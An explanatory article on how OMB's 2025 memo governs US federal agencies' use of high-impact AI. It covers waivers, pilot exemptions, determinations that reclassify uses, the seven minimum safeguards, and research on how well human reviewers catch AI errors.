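# Waivers of safeguards for high-impact AI in US federal agencies

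## How the US government regulates its own use of AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, sets the rules for how US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI). Since April 2025, those rules have required agencies to apply seven minimum safeguards to AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety. They also let each agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard for a particular AI system.

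Some of these systems can seriously affect people's health. The Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET program uses predictive models to find veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. A flawed model could miss a veteran in danger. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program mainly for older people, planned a trial of AI in "prior authorization", the step in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient gets it. Errors there could delay care that a patient needs. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, discusses both systems.

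### What an OMB memo is and whom it binds

OMB prepares the president's budget and also sets many of the rules for how agencies run themselves, from their computer systems to their purchasing. It issues many of them as memos, which are numbered letters from its director to the heads of agencies. The memo on agencies' use of AI is Director Russell Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). He issued it ("the 2025 memo") on 3 April 2025 as M-25-21, the 21st memo of that fiscal year.

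A memo of this kind works more like an employer's instruction than a law, because most agency heads answer to the president and OMB writes on the president's behalf. According to a footnote in the 2025 memo, it governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights or obligations for the public. So it doesn't bind a company that sells AI to consumers, and someone who loses a benefit after an agency skipped a safeguard can't sue under the memo itself.

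Nearly every body in the executive branch has to follow the 2025 memo, including the departments, the armed services, government corporations, and independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), an earlier order on agencies' use of AI, did not cover the independent regulators. The memo applies to old and new systems, and to AI that a contractor builds or runs for an agency. It does not apply to basic research or to AI that is part of a national security system, such as a weapons system. Intelligence agencies do not have to apply the safeguards, though OMB encourages them to. The Department of Defense must apply them outside its national security systems, but it does not have to publish a list of its individual AI uses.

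### The chief AI officer and the basic terms

Vought gave each agency head 60 days to retain or name a chief AI officer. The officer advises the agency head, promotes the adoption of AI, keeps the list of AI uses and oversees compliance with the safeguards. An agency can give the title to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person has significant expertise in AI. At the two dozen large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, the officer must hold a senior executive rank or its equivalent, and is also vice-chair of an AI governance board, which the deputy secretary chairs. At other agencies, the officer must be at least grade 14 on the federal pay scale.

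The post already existed under the 2025 memo's predecessor, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2024 memo), which Shalanda Young, President Biden's OMB director, issued in March 2024. Its requirements were somewhat stricter. Smaller agencies needed an officer of grade 15, and at large agencies a primary role of the officer had to be AI "specifically, as opposed to data or IT issues in general". The 2025 memo omits that last condition. According to Langevin, some officers are career officials with their own staff, while others hold the post in an acting capacity or on top of unrelated work.

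The Department of Veterans Affairs must include programs like REACH VET in its use case inventory, a list of AI uses that each agency must update at least once a year, send to OMB and publish. Such a program may also be high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain kinds of use are high-impact, including assessing patients' risk. An official who finds that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition can issue a written determination, which exempts the use from the stricter rules for high-impact AI.

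Without a determination, the department must apply the minimum practices to the program. These seven safeguards include testing before launch and a way for people to appeal. A named official also signs to accept any remaining risk, a step called risk acceptance.

Two exceptions apply even to AI that is plainly high-impact. The pilot exemption lets an agency run a trial of limited scale and duration without the minimum practices once its chief AI officer has certified the trial. A waiver is a written decision, which only the chief AI officer can make, that a specific AI application need not meet one or more of the minimum practices because meeting them would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations. Each agency describes how it will handle these exceptions in a public compliance plan, which it also sends to OMB.

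### Why a memo and not a statute

Congress has never passed a general law on how agencies may use AI. It has passed several narrower laws, and presidents have added executive orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents to identify what agencies must do about AI.

Two of those laws are the basis for the 2025 memo. The *AI in Government Act of 2020* requires OMB to issue a memo on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years for ten years, and requires agencies to publish plans to comply with it. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, found in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, requires agencies other than the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and, as far as practicable, make them public.

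In the 2020 act, Congress asked for a memo that would "inform" agency policies, "recommend approaches" to removing barriers and "identify best practices" against discrimination and unintended harm. Neither act mentions high-impact AI, the minimum practices or the waiver. OMB created them in the 2024 memo and revised them in the 2025 memo. OMB can therefore tighten, loosen or drop them without going back to Congress, as long as some memo exists. This is useful for a fast-moving technology, because a memo is much quicker to revise than a statute, but it also means that the safeguards depend on each administration's interest in keeping them.

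The statutory timetable has also been a weak constraint. The 2020 act required OMB to issue its first memo within 270 days, by late September 2021, but OMB issued it in March 2024, about two and a half years late. If the 2025 memo counts as the first update, the next is due in 2027 or 2028, depending on whether the two-year interval is counted from that memo or from the old schedule. The 2022 act's requirement to inventory AI uses lasts five years and expires around the start of 2028. Unless Congress renews it, the public list of AI uses will then depend only on executive orders and OMB memos.

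Some members of Congress have tried to put firmer rules into law. The *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* would have added governance requirements for agencies' AI systems to the part of the US Code that deals with federal information policy. In June 2024, Senators Peters and Tillis introduced the *PREPARED for AI Act*, which covered how agencies buy and use AI. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. A broader bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, was introduced in April 2026 and referred to several House committees.

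### From the 2024 memo to the April 2026 deadline

The 2024 memo stemmed from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It had two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, while the 2025 memo has one. The rules were otherwise much the same, with inventories, compliance plans and a waiver power for the chief AI officer. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put the safeguards in place, seven weeks before the change of administration.

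President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It directed officials to immediately review every policy and action taken under the Biden order. OMB then rewrote its memos on using and buying AI. The 2025 memo on AI use rescinded and replaced the 2024 one on 3 April 2025.

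The new memo came with a staggered timetable. Counted from 3 April 2025, the due dates were these:

| Due date | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Retain or name a chief AI officer |
| 2 July 2025 | Convene an AI governance board (large agencies only) |
| 30 September 2025 | Publish a compliance plan, and at large agencies an AI strategy |
| 29 December 2025 | Update internal policies and write one on generative AI |
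| 3 April 2026 | Document the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and publish summaries of determinations and waivers |

According to Langevin, most agencies published their plans in September and October 2025. The important deadline is the last one, 3 April 2026, when the 365 days allowed by the memo end. An agency that had missed the first deadline, in December 2024, got another sixteen months. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, an analysis from Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives the last deadline as 15 April 2026 instead.

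Since the April 2026 deadline, agencies must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with the minimum practices. An agency that wants to keep a non-compliant system running therefore has good reason to seek an exception, and the waiver is the exception OMB designed for systems already past the trial stage.

### The memo in late 2026

The 2025 memo appears to be still in force in December 2026. There is no known amendment or rescission, and agencies have continued to work under it. In its instructions for the annual inventory, the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), OMB cites the memo as one source of the reporting duty and asks for information about waivers. In August 2026 the federal personnel agency advised that some uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside the category that calls for more risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo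 attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The agency would have had little reason to give that advice if the category no longer applied.

OMB has issued at least one more AI memo since. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), released that December, covers contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise, while the earlier 2025 memo has no such expiry date.

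The government has changed its term for AI more than its rules for using it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In November a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, whether a nationwide halt to flights might be related to AI. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026).

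The order defines "superintelligence" by pointing to an existing statutory definition of AI, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. An "SI system" in a federal document may therefore be ordinary software, whereas AI developers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outdoes the best human minds. Giella also found department websites using both the old and new terms in December. The 2025 memo takes its definition of AI from a 2019 defense act, so the new name doesn't change what the memo covers.

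### Speed and safeguards in the same memo

Vought asked agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and deploy AI quickly while keeping strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. The White House promised both when it announced the memo. The two aims can support each other. Langevin argues that people accept AI in areas like healthcare and public benefits only if they trust how agencies govern it. On that view, a safeguard that delays deployment by a few months may be worth the delay.

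When a safeguard delays a launch, the agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, decides whether to waive it. The officer must consult other officials, give the reasons in writing and report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), but does not need approval from outside the agency. The concern is that agencies under pressure to deploy AI will grant waivers routinely. But an agency may rarely need waivers if it can call its system a pilot or determine that it is not high-impact. In that case, a low number of waivers would be weak evidence that the safeguards are in place.

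## Which AI uses must have the safeguards

An agency needs a waiver only if the safeguards apply to its system in the first place, and they apply only to high-impact AI. The AI's output must be a principal basis for decisions or actions that affect rights or safety, and Vought's full definition spells out what that includes:

- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization
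- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- whether people can get essential government services or resources
- people's health and physical safety
- the safety of the public or of critical infrastructure
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and sensitive or classified information

### What counts as a principal basis

These effects cover most of what an agency might decide about a person, so classification usually depends on whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision. The 2024 memo used the same phrase, and neither memo defines it, but the wording implies that the AI need not be the only basis.

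A memo from the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, gives two hiring examples (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). Using an AI tool to score job applicants is probably high-impact if no official can trace how the tool arrived at a score and nothing else supports the resulting decision. Using a tool to analyze how long past hirings took is not high-impact, because it has no bearing on anyone's application.

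Many systems fall between these two, because the AI informs a person who then decides. Under the 2025 memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't exclude all these systems just because an official makes the final decision. But Vought adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. The agency therefore has to judge how much its officials rely on the AI.

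That is hard to measure, as Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, pointed out in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. She said it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would also cover far more systems, including an ordinary search tool that an official consults before deciding.

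### The fifteen presumed categories

Vought lists fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Five of them mainly concern physical danger: safety-critical infrastructure, robots and vehicles that could injure people, measures for attack or active defense, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the design or testing of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed. Another five cover access to government buildings, sanctions and export controls, limits on protected speech, biometric identification in public places, and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision. The remaining five cover much of what the government decides about individuals:

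| Field | Uses presumed to be high-impact |
|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that individuals pose, identifying suspects, forecasting crime, matching faces or fingerprints, monitoring social media, tracking people and vehicles, and informing decisions on bail, sentencing and parole |
| Immigration | Assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who seek to enter or stay, including in asylum, detention and travel approval |
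| Health care | Diagnosis, patient risk assessment and treatment, the medical functions of devices, the allocation of care under public insurance, and the control of insurance costs |
| Benefits and services | Handling requests for critical services, benefits, loans and public housing, deciding continued eligibility, detecting fraud and setting penalties |
| Federal employment | Screening applicants, hiring and firing, pay and promotion, performance management, discipline and reassignment |

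The health care entry covers both REACH VET, which assesses patients' risk, and the AI used in Medicare's prior authorization, which helps allocate care under public insurance.

The list is not exhaustive, so a use that is not on it can still be high-impact. OMB explained this approach in its reply to public comments on the draft of the 2024 memo, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Some commenters wanted to add whole fields, such as any use of AI in health care, while others complained that the definitions would cover harmless uses. OMB rejected both a complete list and a set of risk tiers like the European Union's. It argued that the government has too many missions to list every risky use, and that the risk depends heavily on context.

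Young's longer list in the 2024 memo also included uses in elections, the detection of emotions or deception, decisions on student aid, and recommendations about child custody and adoption. These uses can still meet the 2025 definition, but an agency no longer has to start by presuming that they do.

The trigger for the presumption also changed. In 2024 it applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. In 2025 it applies to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action in a listed category. This is somewhat circular, because the presumption now depends on the same question it is supposed to settle. An official who thinks the AI is not a principal basis could conclude that the presumption never applied, leaving no determination to write down or publish.

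The Department of Health and Human Services plans to use a tool that would read scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". The department placed the tool in a stricter category in 2024, but its 2025 inventory listed it as neither high-impact nor presumed high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. The change might be because the 2025 list of uses presumed high-impact has no entry for education, although the definition of high-impact AI covers access to education.

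### How an agency rebuts the presumption

An agency rebuts the presumption by making a determination, which is easier under the 2025 memo than it was before:

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | "An appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| What it must rest on | A documented risk assessment of the specific system in its context | Written documentation, with no risk assessment specified |
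| When OMB sees it | Within 30 days, with supporting evidence | On request |
| Renewal | Every year | None specified |
| Publication | A summary with the justification | A summary with the justification |

The chief AI officer must still track determinations and can overturn one at any time, but no longer has to agree before a use leaves the category. Vought doesn't say who counts as an appropriate official, and nothing in the memo prevents it from being the manager who wants to launch the system.

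The 2025 memo is inconsistent about when OMB receives determinations. In the body, chief AI officers provide them "upon request", but the table of actions at the end requires agencies to report them directly to OMB annually and 30 days after significant modifications. The table cites a paragraph that deals only with waivers, so the entry may be a drafting error.

OMB's later instructions are more consistent with the body of the memo. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* provides a form and a 30-day deadline for waivers but nothing equivalent for determinations. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) had required chief AI officers to recertify every active determination, report each one to OMB and publish the list. OMB still learns from the annual inventory whether an agency classifies a use as high-impact, but it may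 not learn much about why.

### Reclassification in practice

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories. According to FedScoop, they classified 12% as high-impact and decided that another 110, which were presumed high-impact, were not. Many agencies explained that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at Brookings, called that definition "extremely narrow".

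In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers extract information from records such as warrants. The department reasoned that ELITE's outputs are only addresses in a standard format and aren't a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals. An address can't determine whether someone may be deported, but it can affect where officers look for that person. The department's published reasoning doesn't resolve whether that makes the tool a principal basis for an action.

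Agencies removed more uses from the high-impact category around the April 2026 deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reclassified an AI-powered records management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These were the department's only two deployed high-impact uses, and after the change they no longer had to have the safeguards, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

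These changes may well have been corrections. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant, and OMB's reporting instructions treat drafting documents and summarizing reports as routine commercial uses that agencies can list collectively. A records system may only file documents. But the labels changed just as they began to have consequences, and whether they are now correct depends on how staff use the outputs.

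Health and Human Services classified just two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact and determined that another 13 were not, though they were presumed to be. One of the 13 extracts data about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. The department called it "safety-impacting" a year earlier but now describes it as narrowly focused on extracting key data points. Another tool reads reports about the safety of children released from government care. A very similar tool in the 2024 inventory also recommended which reports to handle first, but the new entry doesn't mention prioritization. If the department dropped that function, the lower classification is easier to defend, because a tool that ranks warnings about children can delay the response to an urgent one.

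Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, questioned whether the department was reading the definition faithfully or to its own advantage. Anex-Ries noted that its justifications were only two sentences long, FedScoop reported.

Some downgrades came with no justification. In July 2026 Homeland Security published a revised inventory in which Customs and Border Protection had moved a mobile identity tool for travelers out of the high-impact category. It gave no reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The department did give a reason for downgrading a database that officers search when screening visa applicants, calling it an advanced search function. The inventory also contained one upgrade, with the Transportation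 Security Administration moving a screening tool called Answer Engine into the high-impact category.

Agencies can also miss high-impact uses from the start. The Small Business Administration identified none in its inventory. In September 2026 its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, found that the agency needed to classify high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

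### OPM's advice on AI in hiring

Pre-employment screening and hiring are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. On 27 August 2026, however, Kupor advised agencies that several common uses of AI in federal hiring are "generally not high-impact". These include drafting job announcements and interview questions, screening résumés and summarizing candidates for an official who then decides, checking a file for missing documents before a final offer, and analyzing completed hirings in aggregate. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the advice was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that treated any AI in hiring as high-impact.

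Kupor accepts that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a use, but argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that review, rather than the AI's output, justifies the decision. Kupor calls this test "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency has to look at what its staff actually do.

Under the test, AI used in résumé screening may find the relevant parts of an application and summarize them against the job's requirements. An authorized official must then review the whole package, apply the requirements and justify the decision from the underlying record. The official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone.

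An agency fails this test if its officials in practice ratify the AI's output without checking the record, and Kupor then requires it to treat the use as high-impact. The same applies to a tool that recommends rejecting applicants if the official's recorded reasons merely restate the AI's. This standard seems more demanding than the one reflected in the short justifications in many inventories. Anex-Ries called the advice generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions.

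That standard may be hard to meet, though. Kupor also wants agencies to cut the average time to hire to 80 days, and a summary saves less time if an official still has to read the whole application. An agency with thousands of applicants gains most from the tool when its officials read least, which is also when the tool becomes a principal basis for their decisions. Staff shortages add to the problem. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If other agencies are similarly stretched, some of the reviews on which determinations rest may involve little actual checking.

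Kupor's main list of uses that are generally not high-impact doesn't mention rating or ranking candidates. In the appendix, Kupor concludes that these too are typically not a principal basis, provided that an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers. The official may review how the tool derived a score "in summary form", so a fairly light check could be enough to exempt a tool that sets the order in which candidates appear.

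Anex-Ries's main objection is that a tool of this kind can assess a candidate, write a summary and make a recommendation, all of which will probably weigh heavily on the decision, and still need none of the minimum practices. ICE had been more cautious about its own résumé-screening tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score candidates. It classified the tool as high-impact in January 2026 and had retired it by July. Under Kupor's advice, an agency could run a similar tool without classifying it as high-impact if its officials checked the scores against the applications.

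OPM consulted OMB on the advice, but Kupor describes it as OPM's view and not an official OMB determination. If the two memos conflict, the 2025 memo prevails. Each agency must still document its own determination, and Kupor supplies model wording with blanks for the facts of the workflow. The wording commits the agency to revisiting the determination if tests or audits show that officials aren't reviewing the AI's work as described. Laws on veterans' preference, disability accommodation and privacy apply either way.

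### The pilot exemption

Vought sets four conditions for the pilot exemption:

- The program is of limited scale and duration.
- The chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- Where possible, people who interact with the AI can opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memo sets no maximum number of users, locations or months. A six-week trial in one office would clearly qualify, and a two-year trial across several states might too if the chief AI officer considered it limited. The officer doesn't have to publish the certification or send it to OMB. The inventory shows which uses are pilots, but agencies have to answer its questions about safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses.

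ICE's license plate reader shows how loosely an agency can apply the pilot label. Homeland Security's inventory lists the tool as operational from September 2025. FedScoop reported that in the July 2026 version, ICE had moved it back to a pilot without explanation and removed all the information about its safeguards. Those entries had previously read "in-progress", so ICE may not have finished the safeguards. The exemption is for pilots of "a proposed AI use case", which seems a poor description of a tool that had been operating for about ten months. Drivers also probably have little chance to opt out of a license plate reader.

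Around the April deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs changed four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired, according to FedScoop. If the department really stopped using them, it was following the memo rather than evading it, because the memo requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

The 2024 memo had no general exemption for pilots, but it excluded AI from the minimum practices in two situations. An agency could try out a product solely to decide whether to buy or adopt it, as long as it didn't otherwise use the product in its operations. An agency could also run an AI system solely to bring that system into compliance, for instance by testing it under controlled conditions. A trial that helped decide real people's claims would generally have needed the safeguards.

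A good argument for the broader exemption is that a trial with real users can reveal problems that a controlled test misses, and an agency may not know which safeguards will work until it has tried the system. Young also encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing, but with strong monitoring and safeguards. The 2025 version relies more on the chief AI officer to keep pilots small and end them.

### Uses outside the memo's scope

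Some uses need neither a determination nor a certification because the memo or its safeguards don't cover them. The largest exclusion is for AI that is part of a national security system. When OMB drafted the same exclusion for the 2024 memo, some commenters feared that an agency could use a trivial national security purpose to exempt AI used in law enforcement or immigration. Others asked how the rules would apply to systems with both security and civilian functions.

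OMB replied that it had no choice, because the executive order behind the memo excluded national security systems from it. It added that federal law limits which systems qualify, and that those systems must meet strict cybersecurity rules. Such rules can stop intruders from tampering with a system, but they don't give people the system misidentifies a way to appeal. President Trump has since revoked the order, but Vought kept the exclusion and pointed agencies to separate policies, such as the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons.

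Agencies in the intelligence community don't have to apply the minimum practices to any of their AI, whether or not it belongs to a national security system. A civilian agency that uses the same software outside a national security system must apply them.

The memo also excludes basic and applied research, unless it aims to develop a particular AI application for an agency's use. This exclusion matters most at science agencies. NASA reported 425 AI uses for 2025 and classified only one as high-impact. It said most of its systems are still in research or discovery, partly because safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. NASA had initially flagged three uses as potentially high-impact but then decided they didn't meet the criteria, according to FedScoop.

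OMB's inventory rules limit the research exclusion somewhat. The *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires an agency to list a research system if it currently controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into operations. This requirement applies to the inventory and does not itself extend the minimum practices to research.

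The memo's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by humans, however much those systems affect people. A program that rejects benefit claims by a fixed formula therefore needs none of these safeguards. Some commenters on the draft of the 2024 memo asked OMB to cover automated decision-making systems explicitly, but OMB declined because such systems don't always use AI.

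### A narrow category and an easy exit

A narrow category has advantages. Testing, impact assessments and monitoring take staff time, and an agency that spends that time on an AI office assistant has less left for facial recognition. If the category covered every tool that plays some part in a decision, officials might also come to treat the safeguards as paperwork.

The number of uses under the stricter rules probably rose from roughly 340 in 2024 to roughly 430 in 2025, so the overall figures don't suggest that agencies have emptied the high-impact category either. The category's share of all reported uses fell to 12%, from about 16% for the two equivalent categories in 2024, but the total number of reported uses grew by nearly 70%. Part of the fall in the share came from NASA's roughly 400 extra entries, mostly research that it had not previously reported. Agencies may still have wrongly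 left out individual systems, which would not be visible in the totals.

An agency can take a system out of the high-impact category more easily than it can get a waiver. A waiver lifts only the practices it names, and it requires the chief AI officer's own decision, a risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days. A determination that the system isn't high-impact removes all seven practices and requires none of these steps. For example, an agency that can't offer people a way to appeal a system's results by launch could seek a waiver of that one safeguard and explain why. Or an official could write that the system only supports human decisions, and the memo would then not require testing, monitoring or appeals.

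An agency can't choose freely between a waiver and a determination, because a determination is valid only if the AI isn't a principal basis for the decision. That depends on how officials use the system from day to day, and outsiders can learn very little about that from a two-sentence summary. The 110 determinations in the 2025 inventories may all be correct, but they far outnumber the known waivers, so they are probably the first place to look for high-impact AI that operates without safeguards.

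## What the seven safeguards require

Vought describes the seven minimum practices in under three pages, so agencies have to work out much of the detail themselves. Testing and the impact assessment come before launch. Monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals and feedback continue as long as the agency uses the system.

### Testing before launch

An agency must test a system before deploying it and prepare a plan to reduce its risks. The testing and the plan must reflect the outcomes the agency expects in real use, and the agency must also identify the expected benefits. The aim is to catch a system that does well in a vendor's demonstration but fails on the agency's own cases. For instance, a suicide-risk model built on data from the general population might misjudge veterans.

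If a vendor doesn't share its code, model or training data, the agency must test the system from the outside. It can send the system queries and check the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. If the vendor runs the test, the agency has to trust the results it reports. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticizes OMB's December 2025 memo on large language models for similarly letting vendors evaluate their own performance.

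An agency also needs to test more than the model's overall accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. For example, if a benefits agency sends its staff only the claims on which the AI has low confidence, nobody reviews the claims it gets wrong with high confidence. The study's experiment covered one model on one task and didn't observe reviewers' decisions, so it can't show how often this happens.

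### The impact assessment

The agency must complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it periodically. The assessment is meant to catch a system that works as designed but is wrong for the job, perhaps because its data don't fit or because the existing process is just as good. It has seven parts:

| Part | What the agency must document |
|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | What the AI is for and what it should improve compared with the existing process, using metrics or qualitative analysis |
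| Data and model | The data behind the AI, how they were collected and prepared, whether they suit the purpose, and any information they contain about legally protected groups |
| Potential impacts | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using AI and of not using it, and plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Reassessment | A schedule for repeating the assessment, and what to do after a significant change to the system |
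| Costs | Direct costs and any expected savings |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who had no part in developing the AI |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person who accepts the risk |

The independent reviewer looks for concerns or gaps that the developers may have missed or played down. The agency must put any comments in the assessment and show them to the person who accepts the risk. But the reviewer can't block a launch, and the memo doesn't bar the reviewer from working for the same manager as the developers.

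The signature makes it harder for an official to claim later that nobody had mentioned a problem. In a footnote, Vought encourages agencies to give this responsibility to officials who are accountable for the results the AI is supposed to achieve. Such an official knows the program well but may have the most to gain from launching the AI. The memo doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk, but it requires agencies to stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible".

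An assessment's usefulness depends on how seriously the agency takes it. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares what two departments wrote about risks in their 2024 inventories. Veterans Affairs discussed REACH VET at length, including the danger that clinicians would rely too heavily on its risk estimates. The Justice Department wrote "None" under key risks for every deployed system it had to assess, including a gunshot detector with well-known accuracy problems. These were inventory entries, not full assessments, but they suggest that the paperwork can become a formality.

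Even a minimal assessment records who accepted the risk and what the reviewer told them. If an agency waived the whole practice, it would not have that record, and no one outside the development team would have to examine the case for using the AI.

### Monitoring after launch

A system that passes its tests can still get worse later as the software, the data or the people it deals with change. Agencies must therefore keep testing it and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", to find harm to its performance or security, including anything that may break privacy or civil rights laws. They must respond to such harm with "appropriate mitigations".

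In the inventory entry for REACH VET that Friedler and Selbst reproduce, the department reported that the model's performance was "degrading over time" and that it was working on an update. It added that all the patients the model identified were still clinically complex and appropriate for attention. That is reassuring, but the model could still be missing other veterans who needed help. Without monitoring, the department might not have noticed the decline, and clinicians would have had little reason to suspect that the list was leaving out more of these veterans.

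### Training and human oversight

Agencies must train the staff who operate high-impact AI to interpret its output, act on it and manage its risks. The training must be periodic and specific to the system. It is supposed to keep staff from misusing a sound output, such as by treating a risk score as a diagnosis, and from accepting a bad one uncritically.

Researchers call this uncritical acceptance automation bias. Young told agencies to train operators to combat it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the European Union's AI Act also names it. Vought's training requirement doesn't mention it, although an agency could still cover it in its training.

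Another practice requires human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". This is meant to keep a wrong output from leading to a wrong decision. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm. Vought recognizes that a person can't always approve each action in time, for example when an automated safety mechanism has to act immediately to prevent an accident. The agency must still decide who oversees such a system and who is accountable for it.

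Oversight can fail even when the official in charge is competent. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a scenario involving Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. A caseworker who believes that the tool simply applies the law may not look for errors in its output. If the tool is wrong, an eligible person loses the benefit, even though a human made the final decision.

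### How well people catch AI errors

Experiments suggest this worry is realistic. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favored men, and a third from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality.

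The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow its advice as the fair model's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the AI 55% of the time. They weren't obeying it blindly, since each choice was between two people and guessing would have matched the AI's advice about half the time.

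The experiment paid participants according to how well an applicant they had chosen performed, which gave them no financial reason to be fair. That limits what it shows about people whose job is to catch bias, though officials also have other goals, such as clearing a backlog. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI, which training could provide.

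Changing the model worked better than relying on reviewers. The fair model reduced gender bias, though not nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is a strong argument against waiving testing, because staff may not catch problems that the agency missed before launch.

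People also find plausible errors harder to catch than obvious ones. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested how well people reporting illegal online content chose the legal provision it broke. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the odds that people chose correctly were about ten times higher if the suggestion was out of scope than if it was a near miss. People stayed more accurate with "evaluative" AI, which sets out evidence for and against the options, than with a conventional recommendation and explanation. The tool's design may therefore matter as much as having a reviewer.

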